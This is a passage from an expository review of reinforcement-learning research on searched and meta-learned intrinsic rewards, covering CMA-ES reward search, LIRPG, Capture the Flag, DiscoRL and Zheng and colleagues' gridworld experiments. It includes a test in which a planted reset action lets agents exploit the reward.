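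V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ², and r = V(before) − V(after).

The agent trains on the sum of this reward and the task reward. This reward has twelve parameters: four weights, four reliefs and four growth rates. The weights can be negative.

The reward is a difference between two drives, so it resembles potential-based shaping, and an agent can't collect unlimited reward by repeating an event. But the agent keeps any relief it has when the episode ends, so the reward can still change which behaviour is best.

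Metoyer compared two search methods, testing 120 candidates with each. One was CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it towards those that scored well. The other drew candidates at random. Metoyer trained agents on each candidate with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for about two million steps, using three seeds on each of the two training tasks. A candidate's score was the average success rate over training (the area under the learning curve), which lies between 0 and 1. Metoyer then retrained the three best candidates from each method with ten new seeds per task and kept the best of each three. This took 1,560 runs in total, 1,440 for the search and 120 for the retraining.

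Metoyer posted the protocol in a public repository before there were any search results. The protocol fixed the search settings, the rule for choosing winners, and the statistical tests for the final evaluation, so the choice of tests could not depend on the results.

Retraining with new seeds lowered the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists, by 0.10 to 0.18, and raised those of all three random-search finalists, by 0.02 to 0.11. A drop is to be expected after choosing the highest of many noisy scores, but that doesn't explain why the random-search scores rose. The final CMA-ES winner scored 0.596, and the final random-search winner scored 0.632.

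### How the selected rewards performed

In the final evaluation, Metoyer trained agents with 20 new seeds for each reward and task. Episodic novelty is an exploration bonus that falls each time the agent sees the same view again in an episode. Metoyer had designed the satiation reward by hand for an earlier paper, with needs for exploring, grasping and opening. The table gives the mean area, with the number of seeds that solved the task in brackets. A seed counts as having solved the task if its success rate averaged at least 90% over the last nine measurements.

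| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey-8x8 (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Episodic novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Satiation, designed by hand | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

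The CMA-ES reward clearly transferred to the held-out task, where it beat the task reward alone, episodic novelty and the random-search reward. All three differences passed the tests fixed in advance. Agents trained on the task reward alone almost never succeeded there. But the evidence comes from a single held-out task, and only 4 of the 20 seeds solved it within two million steps. The area of 0.457 reflects many agents that succeeded in some episodes but not yet reliably.

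The satiation reward solved the held-out task with all 20 seeds, but it had more information than the two selected rewards, which were limited to generic events on every task. For the held-out task, Metoyer had specified that only picking up the key counted as grasping and only opening the locked door counted as opening. On UnlockPickup, where any pickup and any toggle counted, the satiation reward did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

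### Subgoals, or a list of useful events

The parameters make the selected rewards easy to read. In the CMA-ES reward, a single pickup, drop or toggle reduces its need from 0.5 to zero, and these three needs never grow back. The reward therefore pays for the first pickup, the first drop and the first toggle in each episode, and later ones earn nothing. For the pickup, with a weight of 0.632, the payment is 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16. Only the need for new views grows back, in about 258 steps. At the starting level of each need, the payments are:

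| First event in an episode | Selected by CMA-ES | Selected by random search |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.24 | a penalty of at most 0.003 |
| Toggle | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A need that never returns once it is met serves the same purpose as the memory in the Delivery reward, which stopped the robot from earning credit twice for the same package. In DoorKey-8x8, the first pickup has to be the key and the first toggle has to unlock the door. So in a world with one key and one door, the CMA-ES reward gives credit for exactly the subgoals a person would choose.

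The largest bonus, 0.24 for a drop, is harder to interpret as a subgoal. In UnlockPickup, the agent must drop the key because it can carry only one object and needs to pick up the box. In DoorKey-8x8, a drop achieves nothing, and in either task the agent can collect the bonus by dropping the key as soon as it has picked it up. The random-search reward slightly penalizes drops and gives only a very small bonus for pickups, yet the CMA-ES reward showed no advantage over it in tests on the two training tasks. Candidates with a positive weight on drops scored higher on average across all 240, but lower among the 120 random ones. The search therefore provides little evidence that rewarding drops helps.

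The evidence is better for pickups and toggles. Candidates with a positive weight on toggles averaged 0.351, compared with 0.075 for the others, and pickups showed a similar pattern. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that four choices may have mattered most: positive weights on both events and no growth in either need. About one in sixteen random candidates, or seven or eight out of 120, would get all four right, which would explain why random search did as well as CMA-ES on the training tasks.

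The two winners also show that a useful reward need not mark every subgoal. The random-search reward relies mainly on new views and the first toggle, while the CMA-ES reward also gives a large reward for the pickup before the toggle. Similarly, the coarser Delivery sketch has a delivery as its only subgoal, while the finer one adds picking up a package.

A sketch, however, contains conditions that neither reward can express. In the Grid sketch, as long as any lock remains closed, the robot must pick up a key that fits a closed lock. The CMA-ES reward function rewards the first pickup of any object, useful or not, and gives nothing for a second key even if there are five locks. The twelve parameters can make a need grow back, but they can't distinguish a key from a ball or a locked door from an unlocked one. Metoyer's result is better described as a list of useful events, which matches the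 subgoals when the task has one key and one door.

The held-out task has several doors, which fits Metoyer's tentative explanation of the shortfall. The agent has to open the side room's door to get the key, and opening that door or another one uses up the reward for toggling, so opening the locked door later earns no reward. The satiation reward, by contrast, is given only for opening the locked door, and the need keeps growing until the agent opens it.

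This explanation remains untested, because Metoyer's logs don't record which doors the agents opened. The satiation reward also differs from the selected one in both the events it rewards and its growing need for opening doors, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An earlier experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compared versions of the satiation reward on DoorKey-8x8 and found that growing needs did not reliably speed up learning. The median agent first solved the task after about 312,000 steps when needs grew back at the rate used here, and after about 283,000 when they never grew back. Metoyer concluded that the benefit came from the one-time rewards for subgoals. If the same is true with several doors, the choice of events matters more than the growth of needs, but only an experiment that varies the two separately could establish that.

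### The reset action

The final experiment tested whether the CMA-ES reward could withstand an exploit. Minigrid has an action called "done" that normally has no effect in these tasks. Metoyer changed it so that it set all four needs to zero. The reward formula counts this as relief, so an agent that takes the action at the start of an episode receives the entire starting drive, 0.64, as reward. Metoyer recorded a prediction in the protocol that learning would collapse, then trained new agents on DoorKey-8x8.

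With the reset, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of seeds that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. The mean area with the reset was also lower than the 0.286 that agents reached with no intrinsic reward, although those runs used different seeds.

The agents would have earned more by solving the task than by giving it up for the reset. No episode can yield more than 0.64 in intrinsic reward, with or without the reset, and an agent could take the reset action once and then solve the task for almost 1 more. Metoyer had analysed a similar case in the earlier paper, where a reset cut the number of seeds that solved DoorKey-8x8 with the satiation reward from 71 to 2 out of 80. On 200 sampled layouts, the best solutions that included a reset earned at least 1.46, while an agent that never solved the task could earn at most 0.75. Solving the task still earned more reward,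 but PPO failed to learn how.

The reward formula may explain this. Once an agent presses the reset, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles are at zero, and in the CMA-ES reward they never grow back, so those events bring no reward for the rest of the episode. A new agent that chooses among seven actions at random has a 95% chance of pressing the reset within 20 steps, usually before it has done anything useful with the key. It therefore rarely receives the rewards for those events, which were what made the CMA-ES reward helpful. This would explain the loss of the benefit, but not why the agents seem to have done worse than with the task reward alone.

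The agents also don't seem to have formed a fixed habit of pressing the reset. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% that random choice would produce, and their actions remained much more varied than those of agents without the reset.

Selection could not have prevented this, because a candidate's score depends only on what happens during the search. Suppose two reward functions agree on every event in the search environments, but only one also rewards resetting the needs. If no action in those environments resets the needs, agents trained on the two functions receive the same signals, learn the same behaviour and get the same scores. The search therefore cannot favour the safer function, however many candidates it tries. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same weakness in rewards written by people, who have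 particular training situations in mind and check only that the reward works in those.

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. The twelve parameters allow some protection against this exploit. A need with a negative weight that no event relieves would penalize a reset, and a search in a world with the reset could favor such a need. A designer who knows about the exploit can also penalize it directly. In the earlier paper, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 seeds to solve DoorKey-8x8 again, while only 3 did with a penalty of 0.01.

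## Benchmark runs with rewards learned by gradient

Metoyer's two searches needed 1,440 training runs to choose twelve numbers. A reward function that takes screen images as input is usually a neural network with many thousands of weights, far too many to choose by training agents on each candidate. But if a program can calculate the meta-gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the agent's extrinsic return, it can adjust all the weights at once while a single agent learns.

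### The one-step meta-gradient

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced an algorithm of this kind called LIRPG. It is for agents that learn by policy gradient, repeatedly making small changes to their policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected return. Earlier gradient methods for learning rewards worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead.

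Let θ be the parameters of the policy and η those of the intrinsic reward. J is the expected extrinsic return, I is the expected intrinsic return, and λ is the weight on the intrinsic part. Each round has two steps. In the first, the agent updates its policy on the sum of the two rewards, with step size α:

θ′ = θ + α ∂(J + λI)/∂θ.

In the second, the algorithm changes the reward in the direction that would have made the updated policy better at the task. Since η affects the extrinsic return only through θ′, the chain rule gives

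∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η.

The first factor is how the updated policy affects extrinsic return. The second is how the reward affects the policy update, and it equals αλ ∂²I/∂η∂θ because the extrinsic reward does not depend on η. The algorithm multiplies the two and moves η a small step in the direction of the product. It estimates both factors from the agent's own episodes. Strictly, the first factor requires new episodes played with θ′, but LIRPG saves time by reusing the old ones and correcting for the difference between the two policies.

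In a worked example with one state and two actions, left and right, the agent goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 it chooses each action half the time. Going right earns an extrinsic reward of 1 and an intrinsic reward of η, which starts at 0. Going left earns nothing. The policy update uses only the intrinsic reward, with α = λ = 1.

- The expected intrinsic return is pη. Its slope in θ is p(1 − p)η = 0.25η, so θ′ = 0.25η and ∂θ′/∂η = 0.25.
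- The expected extrinsic return is the probability of going right. Its slope at θ′ = 0 is also 0.25.
- The meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

The meta-gradient is positive, so the algorithm raises the reward for going right. With a step size of 1, η becomes 0.0625. The next policy update moves θ to about 0.016, and the agent goes right 50.4% of the time. Once the agent goes right 99% of the time, each of the meta-gradient's factors is about 0.01 and the meta-gradient is more than 600 times smaller than at the start, so the reward changes most while the probability of going right is still near 50%.

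The formula also implies that, in the basic algorithm, η does not change until an episode earns extrinsic reward, because the estimate of the first factor is zero until then. In the room with the locked door, LIRPG could not learn to reward the agent for picking up the key until the agent had opened the door by chance. A search over whole reward functions does not have this problem, because one of its candidates may happen to reward picking up the key.

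When the agent does succeed, the gradient doesn't single out the subgoal. Suppose the policy and the reward have separate parameters for every state and action, and the agent opens the door after 20 steps without repeating a state. With small updates, that episode raises the reward for all 20 steps, including those where the agent only walked. The pick-up can stand out only after many different episodes.

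This gradient also accounts only for the reward's effect through the next policy update. It would miss the benefit of a reward that made the agent explore now and succeed a thousand updates later. Zheng et al. (2020) address this by optimizing the reward over whole lifetimes.

### Atari games and simulated robots

The 2018 experiments compared LIRPG with two controls. One was the same agent trained on the extrinsic reward alone. The other also received a "live bonus", a constant positive reward for every step, which encourages an agent to stay alive longer so that it has more time to score. The experiments used two policy-gradient algorithms, A2C for the Atari agents and PPO for the simulated robots in the MuJoCo tasks.

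For the robots, Zheng and colleagues made the extrinsic reward less frequent by summing it over 10, 20 or 40 steps before giving it to the agent. Their main results use a 20-step delay.

| | Atari | MuJoCo, delayed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15 games | 5 robots |
| Runs per agent and task | 5 of 50 million steps | 10 of 1 million steps |
| Settings for the learned reward | best of several for each game | the same for all robots |
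| Settings for the live bonus | chosen on two games, then fixed | best of four for each robot |
| Learned reward beat extrinsic reward alone | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| Learned reward beat live bonus | 13 of 15 | 4 of 5, about equal on the other |

LIRPG's wins over plain A2C in all 15 Atari games are weaker evidence than they look. LIRPG has extra settings that A2C lacks, and the researchers tried six values for one and four for another. They plotted the best result for each game, while the baseline kept its default settings. If they tried every combination, LIRPG had 24 chances per game. If the learned reward had no effect and the scores differed only by luck, the baseline would have a 1 in 25 chance of the best score in each game, and LIRPG would still win all 15 games with a probability of about 54%. The size of the gains is therefore more informative than the number of wins. On a scale normalized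 by human scores, the improvement exceeded 10% in nine games, but without an equally tuned baseline, it is unclear how much of that comes from choosing the best settings for each game.

The robot experiments are fairer because LIRPG wasn't tuned for each robot, while the live bonus was, and there were twice as many runs. The learned reward helped on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid but hurt on Ant, a four-legged robot.

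### What LIRPG's rewards contained

Zheng and colleagues examined the learned rewards only coarsely. For each Atari game, they took the reward function and policy from the end of a good run, let the agent play for 100,000 more steps without learning, and recorded the mean and spread of the intrinsic reward for each action. The reward for most actions varied a good deal during play, so the function had learned more than a fixed preference for some actions over others, such as firing over moving left.

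This doesn't show in which situations the reward was high. A reward for collecting a key and a reward for visiting an unfamiliar room would both vary from one moment to the next, and averages by action would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require looking at the screens on which the reward was unusually high or low. The reward function also took only the last four processed images as input, so unlike the memory-based Delivery reward, it could not record which subgoals the agent had already reached.

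Another experiment trained the robots' policies on the intrinsic reward alone. They did about as well as policies trained with both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A bonus for staying alive would give a robot no reason to move forward, so the learned reward must have carried information about the task. It also can't have been a purely potential-based shaping reward, which by itself gives an agent no reason to finish a task.

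But the reward network kept learning from the extrinsic reward throughout, so it could correct the policy's current mistakes at each update. A reward that keeps changing in this way does not have to contain a lasting description of the goal. Training a new robot with the final reward held fixed would test whether it does.

The gains may have a simple explanation. These robots normally earn reward at every step, mostly for moving forward. With the delay, 19 steps out of 20 earn nothing. A network that learned to reward forward speed would restore most of the step-by-step feedback that the delay removed, and would speed up learning without representing any intermediate goal. The paper does not compare the learned reward with the original, undelayed one, which would have been an easy check.

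### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

Capture the Flag offers clearer candidates for subgoals. In this video game, each of two teams tries to take the other's flag and carry it back to its own base. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play the game in teams of two on randomly generated maps. The agents received only screen images and game points.

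The extrinsic reward is for winning, and an agent receives it only after five minutes and 4,500 actions. Agents trained on that reward alone learned nothing. The game also awards points for events such as picking up or capturing a flag, so the researchers gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 such events. They adjusted the tables by evolution, not gradient. Thirty agents trained at the same time, and periodically a weaker agent copied a stronger one's policy, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward and setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

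The finished agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. Agents that trained by playing against themselves with the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players. The reward was not the only difference between the two, because the better agents also trained in a population and had a different kind of memory. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested intermediate versions, and the full combination did best.

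The internal rewards also changed over the course of 450,000 games. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often at about the same time.

A flag pick-up is a subgoal in the ordinary sense, since no team can score without one, and it is general because it occurs on every map. The shift away from rewarding pick-ups would make sense if the reward mainly helps beginners, because rewarding pick-ups no longer helps agents win once they can all fetch a flag. In that case, the same reward both represents a subgoal and exists to speed up learning, like the reward for opening boxes that Singh and colleagues found.

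However, the game's designers chose the list of events, and evolution only decided how much each was worth. A table of 13 numbers can't make the reward for a pick-up depend on where the opponents are or whether the team's own flag is safe. The changes in the rewards are also hard to interpret, because agents copied rewards and policies together. A high reward for tagging could have spread because the first agent to have it also had a good policy, and only four increases of 20% are needed to double a reward. Training new agents with the early and late tables held fixed would separate the effect of the rewards from that of the policies copied with them.

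### Rewards for a walking robot

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the meta-gradient to a real robot, teaching a humanoid with 29 joints to walk. The policy learns in simulation from a neural-network reward. An outer loop adjusts that network to increase the robot's return under a "prior" reward, a hand-written sum of terms for speed, balance, smoothness and safety. The outer loop also penalizes the learned reward for ranking actions differently from the prior. The reward network receives more information than the policy, including a map of the ground around the robot.

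In four MuJoCo tasks, agents with this reward learned faster and reached higher scores than agents with the original rewards or with two other reward-learning methods, over five runs each. The humanoid also reached a steady walk sooner than with the hand-written reward. It used about 12% less energy by the researchers' estimates and completed 90% of its real-world trials without falling.

One experiment varied the initial strength of the penalty that keeps the learned reward close to the hand-written prior reward. At strengths of 5, 10 and 20, the robot's score after 1,000 training steps was 47.1, 68.8 and 103.6, while its best score was 124.0, 122.3 and 123.6. The strongest initial penalty sped up learning, more than doubling the early score compared with the weakest, but made almost no difference to the best score.

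Besides learning curves, Lu and colleagues measured gait, energy use and falls. These measures describe the robot's behaviour, but they don't show which moments in a stride the learned reward favoured. The researchers also conclude that the reward contains knowledge that transfers between simulators, because the robot still walked well in a second one. However, they moved the trained policy to that simulator. To show that the reward transfers, they would have to use it to train a new policy there.

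Other recent work searches for rewards without a meta-gradient. *ROOT* (2026) describes a system that revises a robot's reward function based on how the trained robot behaves, keeping a record of earlier attempts. The evaluation covered, among other things, how well the behaviour matched a user's request, and survey participants preferred the system's results to those of other methods. This too measures behaviour, and the paper leaves tasks with several stages, where subgoals would matter most, to future work. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, searched for rewards and observations together on five new tasks and found that searching for either alone often failed. As with the memory-based Delivery reward, an agent may need to observe what the reward depends on.

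### Learning the whole update rule

A reward influences an agent only through the rule that updates its policy from experience, and researchers can use meta-gradients to learn that rule as well. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program could find alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function, an agent's estimate of its future return. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that hardly anyone had compared the different ways of learning such algorithms.

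The largest effort described here is DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. Each agent makes predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. A shared neural network takes in those predictions and the extrinsic rewards, and determines how the agent updates its predictions and its policy. Many agents learn at once in different environments, and the meta-gradient adjusts the shared network to improve their performance.

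The researchers learned one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on two other collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They learned a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and adding more varied training environments improved them. This is much broader evidence of generality than any experiment with a learned reward in this section, but it concerns a rule for learning from an unchanged extrinsic reward, with no intrinsic reward to inspect.

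Oh and colleagues examined what the predictions had come to mean and found that they anticipate events moderately far ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be. The game already gives large rewards, so predicting one is different from recognizing a subgoal that earns nothing. But such a prediction could work somewhat like a shaping potential if it rose when the agent picked up a key and fell when the agent dropped it. Recording the predictions at those two moments would show whether this happens.

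## Gridworld experiments that examine what the learned reward pays for

The tests of LIRPG, the one-step meta-gradient method of 2018, showed little about what its rewards contained. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues switched to gridworlds small enough to plot the learned reward. They also redesigned the method so that one reward function could guide an agent through its whole training.

### A reward function with a memory

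The new reward function is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Its input is every state, action and extrinsic reward in the agent's lifetime so far, plus a marker at the end of each episode. It can therefore give a different reward for the same step in the tenth episode than in the first. The policy chooses each action from the current state alone and carries nothing between episodes except its weights, which change only in response to the intrinsic reward.

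The method scores a reward function by the expected lifetime return, averaged over random starting policies and random tasks. To improve the function's parameters η, it estimates a product of three factors at each step t:

Gₜ × ∂log π(aₜ|sₜ)/∂θₜ × ∂θₜ/∂η.

Gₜ is the extrinsic return over the rest of the lifetime. The second factor is how the policy's weights θₜ affect the probability of the action the agent took, and the third is how the reward function affects those weights through earlier updates. If much extrinsic reward followed an action, the method adjusts η towards rewards that would have made the action more likely.

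Calculating the third factor exactly would mean going back through every update since the agent was new, possibly thousands of them. Zheng and colleagues went back through only five, which cover 20 to 80 steps because the agents update their policies every 4 to 16 steps, depending on the domain. To account for later consequences, a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function, learns to predict the remaining extrinsic return, and its prediction replaces the distant part of Gₜ.

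The discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. A lifetime in the longest domain can last 500,000 steps, but the method in effect evaluates each moment of training by the rewards in the next few hundred steps.

### What the rewards favoured

The experiments used four domains, each with its own learned reward function:

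| Domain | Episodes per lifetime | Most steps per episode | What a new agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | where an invisible goal is |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | which of three objects is worth most |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | that boxes need a key, and which box is worth most |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | which object is good now, since two of them swap values |

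Zheng and colleagues trained new agents on each finished reward and compared them with agents trained on the extrinsic reward, some of which also received a count-based or curiosity bonus. The agents trained on the learned reward did better, but only their reward carried over experience from earlier lifetimes. By rough arithmetic, the reward for Random ABC took about 250 million steps to train, while the agents that learned from it lived for at most 500 steps. Faster learning is unsurprising after that much training, so the plots of the rewards themselves are more informative.

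In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four rooms, and the goal stays in the same cell for the agent's lifetime. A plot of one agent's first 3,000 steps shows that the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal. After that, the reward encouraged it to return to the goal, and the agent stopped exploring. A sketch could express this change only if its features recorded which cells the agent had visited in earlier episodes. The count-based and curiosity bonuses kept drawing agents elsewhere after they had found the goal.

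Random ABC has three objects in a 5 by 5 room, and reaching any of them ends the episode. In each lifetime, A has a random value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C gets an average reward of 0.25 per episode. Trying A once loses that 0.25 on average, because A's average value is 0. But an agent that has tried both can keep going to the better one, which is worth about 0.40 on average, so it makes up the loss within two more episodes.

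The learned reward led agents to make this trial, so it contained a way of finding out which goal was worth reaching. In one lifetime that Zheng and colleagues plotted, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The learned reward favoured A in the first episode, then whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried, and then A again. It was negative on paths to B throughout.

In Non-stationary ABC, A and C are worth 1 and −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was currently best. This made the policy more random, and agents using the learned reward recovered faster after the swap than the others. The interval was fixed, so the reward network could have timed this by counting episode endings. Irregular intervals would have tested whether the reward also helps with unpredictable changes.

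### Key-Box and the evidence for a subgoal

Key-Box comes closest to the planning account. It has three boxes, with values in the same ranges as the objects in Random ABC, and a key that gives no reward but that the agent must pick up before it can open a box. The agent, key and boxes start every episode in new random places, so a reward for following one path would be useless. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward did not learn to open any box, while agents with the learned reward explored nearly optimally.

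The key is a subgoal in the planning sense because fetching it first reduces the problem's width from 2 to 1, as in the Delivery domain with one package. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captures the need for the key, which is the same in every lifetime.

The evidence for Key-Box is less direct than for the other domains because it consists of learning curves, without a plot of the learned reward. The curves would fit a reward for picking up the key, but they might also fit a simpler function that gives a positive reward for opening any box and none for the key. Averaged over many lifetimes, a box chosen at random gives zero reward, so a beginner that opens boxes at random has little incentive to continue. The simpler function might have been enough to get the agent started. Recording the learned reward when the agent picks up the key would distinguish the two explanations.

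Key-Box is easier than its more than 3 billion states suggest, because most of them are different placements of the same five things. Within one episode only the agent moves, with or without the key, so it can reach at most two states for each cell of the grid. This search is trivial for a planner. The learning agent has a harder problem because it needs a policy that works for every placement.

### Without the history or the lifetime objective

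In one ablation, Zheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent reward network with one that received only the current step, and performance fell sharply. In these domains, the history contains what the agent has discovered about its task. The policy has no memory across episodes, but the reward network can store the fact that A was worth 0.2 and convey it through its rewards. Part of the advantage over agents trained on extrinsic reward may therefore come from this added memory, which those agents lacked.

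Another variant scored the reward function by the return of each episode instead of the whole lifetime. The lifetime objective did better in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC, where an agent may have to accept a bad episode to learn something useful. If the agent tries A and loses 0.8, training on episodic return makes the reward function less likely to encourage such trials. The lifetime objective also includes the returns from the better choices that follow, which can outweigh the loss. In Empty Rooms, exploring never requires the agent to give up a known reward, which may be why the lifetime objective made less difference there.

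Lifetime return is the area under a curve of extrinsic reward against training time, so it favours quick learning. An episodic objective also favours quick learning, but it produced rewards that were worse at encouraging useful experiments. The choice of objective therefore also affects which behaviour the learned reward encourages.

### New controls and new learning algorithms

If a reward describes what to achieve, it should still work for an agent that acts or learns differently. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC with three kinds of new agent. The first had its controls reversed, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. The second had four extra actions for moving diagonally. The third used Q-learning, although the reward had been trained with actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly using a value estimate. The reward helped all three. The researchers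 explain that it worked with the new controls because it rewards changes in the agent's state, whichever action causes them.

They also compared the reward with two ways of carrying over a policy. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt to a new task after a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy whose memory covers the whole lifetime. In a new task, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through that memory.

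When the controls stayed the same, RL² did better than the learned reward. Agents using RL² or MAML, the two policy methods, performed well from the first episodes because they could already move around the grid. An agent with the learned reward started from random behaviour, but eventually overtook MAML and roughly matched RL². Both policy methods did poorly with reversed controls, and there was no clear way to use the old policies with diagonal moves or Q-learning.

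The reversed controls are a hard test for RL², because every task in its training used the normal ones. An RL² agent trained on tasks with varying controls might learn to check its controls and adapt. The learned reward needed no such training. An engineer who expects to change a robot's motors or learning algorithm has a reason to store knowledge in a reward. Otherwise, RL² would be the better choice.

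### How well the charge of mere speed fits

These experiments found much that Bonet and Geffner's complaint about mere speed leaves out. The plots show recognizable strategies, such as trying each uncertain object once. The transfer tests do measure how well new agents learn, but a reward that worked only because of a quirk in one learner would be unlikely to help agents with different controls and a different algorithm.

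The experiments give the planning answer only limited support. Three of the four domains mainly require the agent to deal with uncertainty or change, which the theory of width doesn't cover. Key-Box has a real subgoal, but it always has one key, the same three boxes and the same grid size. New agents with different controls or algorithms were tested only in Random ABC, so nobody tested whether a reward involving the key transfers to them.

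Planning researchers would also want to see Key-Box on a larger grid, with several keys that fit different boxes, since Drexler and colleagues tested their learned sketches on larger problems. The Key-Box reward network passes the grid through a layer of fixed size, so as built it could not take a larger grid as input. Zheng and colleagues also did not measure how hard it is to get from one rewarded event to the next. Their results are compatible with rewards that capture general, low-width subgoals, but the experiments do not test whether those subgoals apply to problems of any size or have low width.

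### Learned rewards on robot arms

The closest later experiment is in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024), which keeps the recurrent reward and the lifetime objective but drops the meta-gradient. It treats the reward network as a second agent, whose action at each step is the reward it gives the first agent, and trains it by ordinary reinforcement learning. This simplifies the calculation because gradients don't have to pass back through the first agent's updates, but the training signal may be noisier.

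The learned reward was tested on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or closing a door. Each new policy trained for only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. The reward network had been trained using detailed, hand-designed rewards, but in the tests it received only a signal of success or failure. On all three single-task benchmarks, policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than policies trained on the hand-designed rewards. Policies trained on the success signal alone made almost no progress.

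These experiments test generality further than the gridworld experiments do. When the goal or the objects were in new positions, the reward worked as well as in training. In a harder benchmark, the reward was trained on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door and sweeping a puck, and tested on five others, such as pulling a lever. New policies still improved with the learned reward, but they succeeded much less often than on the training tasks. Perhaps the reward captured something about each kind of task but little about what the tasks share.

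Pappalardo and colleagues summarize their result as faster learning and did not analyse which events earned high rewards. The planners' complaint therefore fits this experiment better than it fits Zheng and colleagues' work. Pappalardo and colleagues also had the network learn an advantage function, a direct estimate of how good each action was, instead of a reward. This did slightly better, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a learned training signal of some kind.

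In *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to provide a different form of intrinsic motivation. The network proposes actions directly, and the agent follows an equal mixture of these proposals and the choices of a simple Q-learner. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown average payouts.

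What the network learned depended on what stayed the same between lifetimes. If all ten arms got new payouts each time, it tried different arms at first and then settled on one. If the first arm was always the best, it favoured that arm from the first step. When payouts could change within a lifetime, it explored more if they changed more often. So even in a task with no intermediate states, and therefore no subgoals, an intrinsic signal trained across lifetimes can capture what those lifetimes have in common.

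### Exploration without an intrinsic reward

RL² had no exploration bonus and no intrinsic reward, yet it did better than the learned reward when the controls stayed the same. This raises the question of how much of what Zheng and colleagues' rewards captured needs to be in a reward at all. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which an agent should learn to explore even though its training objective contains only task reward:

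- Tasks repeat, so that information from one episode is useful in later ones.
- The agent remembers earlier episodes.
- Training gives an action credit for rewards in later episodes.

The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It played three-armed bandits and versions of Frozen Lake, a gridworld where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. After every episode, a new task began with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. The table gives the reward on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method that tries each arm in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best.

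| Average episodes per task (n) | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Shortening the agent's memory had a similar effect. When Rentschler and Roberts cut the agent's record in Frozen Lake from 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to 256, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.120. In the bandits, the score stayed above 0.5 with records as short as 64 tokens and fell to about zero at 32.

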